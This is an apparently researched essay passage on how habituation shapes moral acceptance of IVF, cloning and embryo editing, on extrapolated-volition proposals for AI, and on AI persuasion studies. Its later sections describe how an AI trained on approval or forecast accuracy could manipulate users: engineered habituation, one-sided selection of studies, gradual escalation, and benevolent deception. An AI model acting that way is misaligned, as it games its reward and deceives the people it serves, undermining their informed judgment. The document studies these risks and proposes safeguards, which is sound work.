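Kahane points out that the debunking argument seems to require objectivism, the view that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes. Someone who thinks that our deepest concerns create values, rather than detect them, has no reason to worry that those concerns fail to detect anything. Kahane finds it odd that people might have to change their minds about practical questions merely because they changed their theory of what morality is.

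Street rejects objectivism, partly because she thinks objectivists can't answer the evolutionary argument. But she doesn't conclude that all moral judgments are equally good. On one view she describes, a judgment is correct for a person if it would survive a thorough comparison with all of that person's other values. A man who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse is mistaken if he would give up that judgment after such a comparison. On the same view, habituation discredits a woman's approval of IVF only if that approval and her other values conflict. They might conflict if she believes that embryos have a right to life and has never thought about what happens to the spare ones.

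Gorovitz took an intermediate view. He thought that whether an embryo counts as a person is a decision for society, like the age at which someone becomes an adult, rather than a fact for scientists to discover. Still, he insisted that such decisions can be wrong. American slaveholders who denied that Africans were persons, for example, relied on skin colour, which is morally irrelevant. He thought the morally relevant question about a fetus was whether it could feel. How used people are to hearing about IVF is no evidence of that, so habit would be a poor basis for the decision even if no independent truth settles it.

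However, people who reject objectivism face a problem if habituation also changes a person's other values. Her approval will then agree with everything else she believes, much as people who have adapted to a lack of choice may be sincerely content. Street's comparison would not reveal a problem unless she also cared about how she acquired her values. Most people seem to care about this, at least when they discover that somebody has manipulated them.

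Factual beliefs that come from repetition, such as the belief that IVF is safe, are open to criticism whether or not moral truths exist.

### Would the verdict survive knowledge of its origins?

A practical test is to tell people how they came to hold a verdict and see whether they still hold it. Kahane quotes the philosopher Roger Crisp, who recommends asking whether any moral intuition comes from one's upbringing, the authority of others or mere likes and dislikes. For a new technology, we could also ask whether the intuition comes from having encountered the technology often or hardly at all.

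To pass the test, someone who hears that habit produced her view should accept that this may well be true and still be able to say what supports the view. The support should not depend on the same habit, and she should be willing to apply it to similar cases. Stubbornly dismissing the explanation should not count as passing. If she fails, she has learned that she needs to think further, but not that the opposite view is correct.

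A supporter of IVF for married couples can defend her view fairly well even if she learns that she holds it mainly because IVF was ordinary by the time she grew up. She can point to millions of healthy children and to couples who would otherwise have had none, and opponents in 1978 would have recognized both as relevant. On the loss of embryos, she could borrow Kass's argument that couples who try for a child through intercourse also accept that many embryos will be lost. He saw no disrespect in the loss if IVF loses embryos at a similar rate and nobody wants the loss or can avoid it. But his argument does not cover clinics that deliberately discard embryos with genetic defects. A supporter who had never thought about that practice would have to find another defence of it or limit her approval.

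Condemnation of human cloning gives a more mixed result. Very few people who condemn it can have had any contact with it. An opponent who learns that she rejects cloning mainly because it is strange can still say that a cloned child might be seriously ill, and there is no record of healthy cloned children to reassure her. This risk supports a ban for now, but not the view that cloning would be wrong even if it were safe.

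For the stronger view, she might use Kass's argument that people need to be clear about who their parents are, since a clone would be something like a late-born twin of the person copied. Kass applied this consistently, as he also opposed encouraging embryo donation and surrogacy, and he defended adoption because the children already exist and need a home. An opponent of cloning who accepts donated embryos can't simply borrow his argument. If she finds no other, she has only her unease, which isn't enough to condemn cloning. But expecting the unease to fade is an equally bad reason to approve of cloning, since it would probably fade even if cloning were wrong.

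## Predicting what people would come to endorse

People who reject a technology today may accept it in thirty years, and anyone acting on their behalf has to decide whether that later opinion should count now. AI researchers face this question because some have proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. To do that, the AI must predict how people's opinions would change, and some of the change it predicts may come from people getting used to the technology.

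### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), is the best-known version of the proposal. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew where the diamond was would hardly help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to help humankind similarly by working out what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they want to be and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act where those wishes broadly agreed.

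The proposal allows for moral growth. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and Yudkowsky suspected that some common practice today would horrify us if we thought about it long enough.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to leave out desires that people would not want it to count. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred truly wants. An AI could likewise discount approval that comes from habituation, if people would disown that approval once they knew how they had come by it.

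Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The distance is short if they would readily agree, and longer if they would need extended education and argument first. Habituation doesn't fit this scale well. An opponent of embryo editing can easily understand, and may well believe, that she will stop minding it within twenty years, but this gives her no reason to stop minding now.

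Predicting that people will accept a technology is therefore different from finding that they would give it their *reflective endorsement*, meaning approval that survives full information, careful thought and knowledge of how the approval arose. An AI could predict a 2056 poll to the nearest percentage point without knowing how much of the approval would survive those conditions. Scoring its forecasts against later polls would even reward it for factoring in habituation, because the respondents will have got used to the technology.

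### Would a fully informed person still be the same judge?

Philosophers had already proposed similar tests for what is good for an individual. According to these *full-information theories*, something is good for a person if they would want it knowing all the relevant facts. These theories don't address what is morally permissible, but an AI that extrapolated moral views would face many of the same problems.

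The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, and the desires that survive are rational. In a passage that Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that "repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". Because repetition is part of the test, if a woman pictures an IVF laboratory every day until her unease fades, we can't tell from the test whether the facts or the repetition removed it. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper similarly complains that Brandt seems to confuse psychological conditioning with rational deliberation.

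Peter Railton's version is based on what a fully informed person would want his actual, less informed self to want. Luke Muehlhauser and his pseudonymous co-author crazy88 explain the advantage in a post on the forum LessWrong. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up the times. His fully informed self would already know them and so wouldn't want to look them up, but he could still advise his actual self to do so.

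J. David Velleman objected in 1988, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, that the same facts can be presented vividly in different ways, and that what a person wants afterwards may depend on the presentation. For example, an accurate film of a needle entering an embryo might leave viewers with a different opinion of IVF than an accurate film of a couple with their newborn.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable because people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, a woman who has been through five years of fertility treatment can no longer find out what contented childlessness would have been like for the person she was before. Sobel also rejected the suggestion that she could, in theory, live each life in turn, forgetting the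 previous ones, and then get all her memories back. He replied that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and that the process might drive her insane.

Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. First, a fully informed advisor might not care about the same things as the person she advises. For example, she needs empathy to grasp how much a tactless man hurts his friends, but if he has no empathy himself, he may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for him. Second, some choices are between lives that only very different kinds of people could appreciate. An advisor who could appreciate them all would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

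These objections apply to habituation too. Anyone who learns first-hand what it is like to live with a technology for twenty years also becomes more used to it, so information and familiarity are hard to separate even in an idealized person.

These objections may not apply to more modest theories. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information, so a theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that an AI would use extrapolation to find out what people value, not to define it, so the method could be useful even if somewhat inaccurate. Shemmer argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) that what our informed selves could reasonably want us to want depends on what they could reliably tell us. An AI that accepted this limit would count changes due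 to evidence and arguments it could pass on now, but not changes that take years of contact.

### An invented forecast

Suppose that 40% of a country's adults accept embryo editing to prevent severe diseases, and an AI forecasts that 80% will accept it in thirty years. The AI attributes 10 points of the rise to evidence that the children are healthy, 5 to argument, 15 to cohort replacement and 10 to habituation. How many people "would come to endorse" editing depends on which causes it counts:

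| Causes counted | Approval |
|---|---|
| All four | 80% |
| All except habituation | 70% |
| All except cohort replacement | 65% |
| Evidence and argument only | 55% |
| None | 40% |

Suppose the AI may recommend a technology only if two-thirds of people would endorse it. It would recommend editing if its prediction left out only the effect of habituation, but not if it also left out the effect of cohort replacement.

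Cohort replacement is harder to judge because it raises approval without changing anyone's mind. To decide whether its 15 points should count, the AI has to know why young people approve. They may have learned that edited children are healthy, or they may have grown up when editing was ordinary. Among people who changed their minds, evidence and argument produced 15 of the 25 points. If the same proportion holds for the young, 9 of their 15 points count and the total is 64%, just short of two-thirds. To reach two-thirds, nearly 12 of the 15 points would have to come from reasons.

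The AI also has to decide whose views to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the wishes of people now alive. The AI would then predict what today's seventy-year-olds would think if they lived to see the evidence, and would ignore that younger people will replace them. If it counts future people instead, it gives a say to a generation whose views depend on today's decision, since nobody in the country will grow up with editing if it is banned there.

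### Ways to separate the causes

An AI with good models of people could simulate them learning about the technology without years of contact. To see how information and contact interact, it would need to run four versions. In the invented country, suppose approval among people now alive stays at 40% with neither, and reaches 52% with information alone, 50% with contact alone and 65% with both. Separately, information adds 12 points and contact adds 10, but together they add 25. The extra 3 points come from people who need both, perhaps because they will look at the evidence only once the idea has stopped upsetting them. If so, habituation does not discredit their approval by Kahane's standard, since it only allowed them to respond to reasons. But an AI that simulated information without contact would leave them out. Velleman's problem remains too, because the simulation has to present the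 information in some particular way. Simulated people who deliberate for long enough may also get used to the technology by thinking about it.

An AI could also simulate how people would respond to bad news, such as many edited children developing cancer, and see who would withdraw their approval. This may be the most useful method for studying cohort replacement, because it works on people who have never changed their minds. If a young supporter who has never read a study would reconsider after such news, she approves partly because she believes editing is safe. But someone who approves because parents should be free to choose might not be swayed by the news, so the AI would also have to try counterarguments. It would need to compare responses to serious and trivial news as well, because people who panic at any scandal are not weighing evidence.

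A third method consults a person at several stages. Muehlhauser and crazy88, drawing on an idea of Nick Bostrom's, suggest simulating versions of a person from different starting times and along different life paths, then having some of them form a parliament that votes and makes trades. This responds to another of Sobel's objections, that a person's informed selves at different times may give conflicting advice. It would also represent the person before they got used to the technology. But someone has to allocate the seats. If a woman is unused to editing for five years and used to it for forty, and the AI picks moments from those years at random, about eight-ninths of her representatives will be used to it. Giving each of the two periods half the seats would avoid that, but it would also be a decision about how much familiarity should count.

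Finally, an AI could decline to extrapolate. Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought an AI needed different precautions and should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down when people's future wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory. He also suggested that predicted regret should stop an action more easily than predicted approval should start one, although he soon decided this rule might not belong in the AI's initial design.

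Other papers object to extrapolation more broadly. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, argues that an AI following extrapolated wishes would deceive people if it concluded that their idealized selves approved of benevolent deception. The paper proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no such conclusion could override. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a hidden goal for humanity that AI must help us discover. On its account, people instead have the detailed, particular morality of their own culture.

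An AI that does not extrapolate from present opinion may simply follow it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will reinforce them and entrench moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. They would prefer AI systems to learn how moral views have changed.

### How well AI systems model moral change

Qiu and colleagues built 18 language models to stand in for people from the 13th to the 21st century by further training modern models on texts from each century. One of their tests measures how well an AI can predict later values from how values changed in earlier centuries. Some methods project past changes forward, while others only keep up with current values. With one common training technique, the best method that projects changes forward scored 29.5, and the best method that doesn't scored 23.3. With another technique,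 the scores were 31.3 and 31.7, so the highest score overall came from a method that made no forecast.

Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They acknowledge that their stand-ins have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and that their texts, which are nearly all in English, lack cultural diversity.

A bigger problem for the question of endorsement is that an AI scores well if its values resemble those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which direction of change is better, so an AI could do well by predicting the effects of habituation or propaganda. In the invented country, a forecast of 80% would score better than an answer of 55%, even if only 55% of people would endorse editing on reflection.

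Models of past people may also reflect hindsight. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that asking a modern model to imagine an earlier date does not reliably remove its later knowledge. The ProgressGym stand-ins began as modern models, so they may have the same problem. Yakura and colleagues used Talkie, a model trained from scratch on English texts published before 1930. Researchers could use such a model to forecast the acceptance of contraception and compare the forecast with what happened. But Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to a historical model does not establish what people of the time believed.

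Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested how well language models know the history of public opinion. For *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 pairs of survey results, each pair from the same question asked in the same country in two different years. They asked six models to estimate the percentage of people who chose each answer. The models tended to get the direction of large shifts right but underestimated their size. They got the direction of these shifts right 82% to 94% of the time for attitudes to family and priorities in life, but only about half the time for democracy and social inequality. Naming the year in the question hardly helped.

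*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four newer models on 40 countries and found that their picture of each country was broadly accurate but out of date. When the question gave no year, the models' answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In countries that had moved steadily in one direction, a model typically captured between 45% and 68% of the change. In the six countries that had reversed direction, the models reproduced both the reversal and at least half of the movement in only 4 of 24 attempts. A forecaster with this weakness would probably have missed the fall in Americans' acceptance of birth control in 2026, if that fall was real.

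Language models are better at judging individual cases by present standards. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used a method that looks for mutually consistent answers without human labels. Models trained on these answers did as well as or better than models trained on human labels. But searching for consistency would not necessarily remove the effects of habituation, because a habit that has influenced many judgments can make them consistent with one another.

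None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to moral change. They test whether a model can estimate the 40% and the 80% in the invented forecast, but not the four numbers in between. Better forecasting alone would not supply those numbers, because the opinion surveys used to check the forecasts rarely record why people changed their minds. Researchers would need experiments that vary information and contact separately and run much longer than the longest repetition study, which lasted two weeks.

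### Does filtering out habituation impose a view?

One could reply that no judgment is free of habituation. People who reject embryo editing today are used to ordinary conception and inherited disease. Removing only the habituation of the next thirty years would treat people's current habits as neutral, which is a form of status quo bias, but removing all habituation would leave the AI with no human judgments to consult.

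Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists several ways to idealize a person, including giving them all the relevant information, having representatives of different perspectives argue and vote, and eliminating "biases". Someone has to decide what counts as a bias. If people lose their unease, a designer who agreed with Kass might say they have become callous, while one who agreed with Caplan might say the unease was the bias.

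The philosopher David Enoch questions why we should idealize people's attitudes. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the watch might show the wrong time. But if the watch's reading determined what time it was, there would be no such reason to check them. Similarly, if people's approval makes a technology acceptable, it is unclear why we should idealize that approval first.

Sobel had earlier attacked full-information theories, but in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) he argues that information gives people a more accurate understanding of what an option would be like. He compares this to tasting ice cream carefully, after cleansing the palate so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't affect the flavour. He is discussing personal well-being, but his argument suggests how an AI might deal with habituation. It could keep the effects of contact that improve people's understanding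 of a technology and remove those that distort it. Designers would still have to judge which effects are which, but they could give reasons that others could examine.

Yudkowsky would use people's extrapolated wishes to determine what the extrapolation itself should count. This reduces the designers' influence but does not remove it. He acknowledged that programmers choose the starting point and that different starting points might lead to different stable results.

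Counting habituation is also a choice, since it gives extra weight to whatever people happen to encounter. Designers have to choose, but they can make the choice visible by having the AI report every total and its causes, not just the 80%. Nobody in the invented country would need to settle the dispute if a simple majority were enough, because evidence and argument alone bring approval to 55%. With a two-thirds requirement, citizens would have to decide whether to count the opinions of people who will accept editing partly because they grew up with it.

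## AI systems that could produce the acceptance they predict

An AI that forecasts how many people will accept embryo editing may also talk to millions of those people every day. If its developers reward it for people's approval, it can get the same approval ratings by finding an option people have good reason to like or by changing people until they like the option it already has.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's developers had trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, which taught it that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although nobody set out to manipulate her.

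Rewarding an AI for accurate forecasts instead of approval still gives it an incentive to produce the acceptance it predicts. Suppose an AI predicts that 80% of the public will accept embryo editing in thirty years, and developers score the forecast against the polls. If acceptance seems to be heading for 75%, the AI would score better by persuading another 5% of the public itself.

### How a system could raise acceptance

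*Engineered habituation* means deliberately arranging exposure, defaults or small steps so that people come to accept an option. An AI assistant could mention a technology often and in passing, until it sounded ordinary. It could preselect embryo screening on a clinic's form, and many people would probably keep the default, as they do with organ donation. Or it could begin with a use that few people oppose, such as preventing a fatal disease, and propose each further use only once people had got used to the last.

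An AI could also change what people believe. If ten studies of gene-edited children were reassuring and ten were worrying, an AI that mentioned only the reassuring ones would badly mislead people without saying anything false. It could tailor its arguments too, stressing family to one person and medical progress to another.

Human campaigners already do all of this, but an AI can do it in private conversations, adjusting to each reply, so critics have little chance to notice or answer. A system trained on approval could also learn the same methods without anyone planning it.

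### Which version of a person should judge?

AI researchers often model a task as a series of steps, with a reward function that scores each one. The AI looks for the way of acting that earns the highest total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function:

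total = *R*θ(step 1) + *R*θ(step 2) + … + *R*θ(last step)

Someone has to decide which θ to use. It could be the person's initial state throughout, her final state throughout, or her current state at each step.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would now rate each exposure at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100. The AI should therefore leave him alone according to his initial views, but convert him according to his final ones. If each exposure is scored by the views Bob holds at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him scores better than leaving him alone as long as the AI plans at least three steps ahead.

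With three options, each of the three standards can give a different answer. Suppose a woman opposes embryo editing, and her assistant has to pick one option for three months: leave the subject alone, mention it weekly or mention it daily. At first she would rate these options 0, −1 and −5 per month. After a month of weekly or daily mentions, she is used to the idea and would rate them 0, 2 and 3.

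| Option | Total by her initial views | Total moment to moment | Total by her final views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the subject alone | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Mention it weekly | −3 | −1 + 2 + 2 = **3** | **6** |
| Mention it daily | −15 | −5 + 3 + 3 = 1 | **9** |

Silence scores best by her initial views, daily mentions by her final views, and weekly mentions by moment-to-moment judging. If the assistant can switch partway, the best plan under moment-to-moment judging is to start with weekly mentions and then move to daily ones, which scores −1 + 3 + 3 = 5. The small steps result from the scoring rule alone.

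Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. An AI that maximizes a person's moment-to-moment ratings will change her if she would give higher ratings on average afterward and the AI plans far enough ahead. Making the AI plan less far ahead does not reliably prevent this, because some kinds of influence bring rewards immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away and reduces trust in the website only later.

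They think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles judging by people's final views. People rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

Judging by initial views can lock people into their mistakes, even though it seems safer. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developers recorded his preferences, the AI would try to keep him believing them. Similarly, a system that had learned the public's views on IVF in 1970 might have tried to preserve objections that many people later had good reason to drop.

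### How far AI systems shift political opinion

Some of the early evidence came from studies of writing aids. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected what they wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

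Members of the same team published two more experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) reports that suggestions favouring standardized tests in schools moved people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Views shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so their content can't fully explain the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

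*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports far larger experiments on conversation, in which 76,977 British adults took part, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Using personal information about the participant added less than half a point, so tailored argument may be less of a danger than people fear.

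A second set of experiments compared AI systems with human experts, including champion debaters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Of the people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for, 48% ended up supporting it.

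### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Researchers questioned 2,782 people from the 2026 experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Suppose 40% of the public accept a technology, and the public's ratings of it have a standard deviation of 28 points, as assumed earlier for repeated headlines. If moral ratings moved as much as these political opinions, one conversation with each person would raise acceptance to about 58%. Ten months later, acceptance would have fallen to about 43%. The remaining effect would be about as large as the moral repetition effect.

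However, people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset that could help answer it, collected from people who discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks.

### Facts or repetition?

Persuasion in conversation seems to depend mostly on factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation in the 2026 experiments. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

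The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, so this is weaker support than it seems for the view that people follow reasons. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. People responded to what looked like evidence, and they would apparently have responded much the same way if it had been wrong. Such a change of view is not reason-tracking by the definition used in this report.

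Information also seems to change opinions more than actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how much a conversation changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour, such as signing a petition. An AI that talked people into accepting a technology might not get them to use it.

Repeated exposure to an AI's opinion can change people's judgments even when the AI gives no arguments. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased. But deferring to a trained system is fairly sensible when judging faces, and less so when judging right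 and wrong.

### Moral judgments, and the acceptance of a technology

Political opinions are not moral verdicts. Far less research deals with moral judgment, and what exists is weaker.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale of immorality. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot, which argued for leniency on cases the person had rated above 5 and for strictness on cases rated below 5. When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of cases discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

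A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral cases are a weak check on this because their average rating was already close to the midpoint. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction of the push at random would have been more convincing.

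One of the 2026 writing experiments did include technologies. Participants wrote about genetically modified organisms, fracking, the death penalty or voting rights for felons, and their views moved towards the assistant's side compared with weeks earlier. Neither news account gives a separate figure for genetic modification, and attitudes to it could be about safety or price as much as morality.

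The closest evidence on the moral acceptance of a technology concerns AI. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Afterwards, they more readily agreed that it is acceptable to seek advice, emotional care and friendship from AI. Their acceptance of sharing intimate information with it increased most. Giving some of the chatbots personal information about the user did not make the increases larger.

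Nobody had asked the chatbots to argue for their own acceptability. Habituation could explain the result, but participants also found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days passed, so they may have been learning from experience. The study can't separate these two explanations. It can't even show that the conversations caused the change, because it had no comparison group without a chatbot.

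There seems to be no experiment yet in which an AI tries to make people morally accept a new technology and researchers follow them for months. The political results make it likely that an AI could shift such views for a while, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could produce lasting acceptance.

### When is influence on values legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues count an AI as influencing someone if her views develop differently than they would have had the AI done nothing. By that definition, an AI influences her whether it accurately tells her that gene-edited children are healthy or warns her that they are ill. One could object that all information changes people, so influence by AI is no special cause for worry.

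Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, accepts that values are malleable. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to cause both. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* describes the risks that AI could change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. An AI that froze everyone's present opinions would therefore also be unsafe. Ammann suggests judging a change partly by how far people direct it themselves, but this requires an account of what directing it involves.

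One consideration is whether the persuasion is open. A sound medical study is just as good a reason after you learn that its sender hoped to persuade you, but a one-sided selection of studies loses much of its force once you know how they were chosen. If a method works only while people are unaware of it, they are not directing the change in their views.

Consent can make it acceptable to deliberately get someone used to something. A medical student who feels sick at dissections might ask for help getting used to them, and most people wouldn't call that help manipulation. Moral objections are different, because someone who sincerely thinks embryo editing is wrong has no reason to want to lose her objection. Accepting an app's terms of service hardly counts as consent to having one's moral views changed.

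AI persuasion can also have consequences that are hard to reverse, even though its effect on opinion fades. If a referendum takes place while the effect lasts, the resulting law may stay in force long after the effect has gone, and status quo bias may then make voters favour keeping it.

The most useful question may be whether the AI would have argued the other way if the evidence had been different. An assistant told to win approval for embryo editing would not. Its users might weigh every argument carefully and still end up with a view that depends on the assistant's instructions rather than on how the edited children are doing. Information helps people follow reasons only if whoever supplies it would also have passed on bad news, which is also the best answer to the objection that all information changes people.

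That standard may be too strict for human advocates. A defence lawyer argues for the client whatever the evidence, and we accept this because the prosecution gets to reply. One-sided persuasion by an AI might also be acceptable if people heard from an equally capable opponent, but in a private chat they usually don't.

### Safeguards

Developers could measure an assistant's effect on acceptance by comparing its users with a randomly chosen group whose assistant never brings the technology up. If acceptance is near 50%, detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% probability takes about 4,400 people in each group, which is easy for a service with millions of users. The comparison would understate the effect if the two groups talk to each other. It also wouldn't show whether the exposed users had learned something or merely got used to the idea. Adding a third group that received a balanced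 briefing from an independent source would help distinguish the two.

Disclosure is easier, but the usual kind, labelling content as AI-generated, does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policies moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, though nearly everyone believed it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested an EU label for AI-generated content on a chatbot. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect. This makes sense, since an argument's soundness has little to do with who wrote it, while an intent to persuade is a reason to suspect that something has been left out. But even a relevant warning can fail.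 Dolan reports that telling people about the writing assistant's bias, before or after they used it, did not reduce the shift in their views.

Another safeguard is to judge a proposal by views that people recorded before the AI began talking to them about it. To avoid locking those views in, researchers could ask people at the time what would change their minds. Most women in the 1978 Harris survey, for instance, wanted IVF to wait for tests of its effect on birth defects. Researchers could later check whether that condition had been met, without asking people who had since got used to IVF. But people can't list in advance every argument that might rightly persuade them.

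Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which an AI may act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the AI doing nothing. This rule would protect the woman in the example above from both weekly and daily mentions. But it would also forbid telling her anything she would at first rather not hear, even if it were true and important. They acknowledge that in many situations the rule would prevent the AI from acting at all.

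Developers could also separate the system that makes proposals or forecasts from any system that talks to the public, and give the forecaster no reward that depends on opinions it can affect. This would remove the incentive to make a prediction come true. Separation works poorly if one company runs both systems, because whoever builds persuasive models can decide which positions they will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Even with separate systems, publishing the forecast could influence people. Those who read that 80% of the public will soon accept embryo editing may take this as a sign that it is acceptable.

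The EU's AI Act bans only the worst forms of AI influence. It prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that used invented statistics to frighten patients into a dangerous treatment could well fall under the ban. An assistant that made embryo editing seem ordinary through years of accurate but one-sided remarks probably would not, because it would be hard to show that any particular user had been deceived or harmed.
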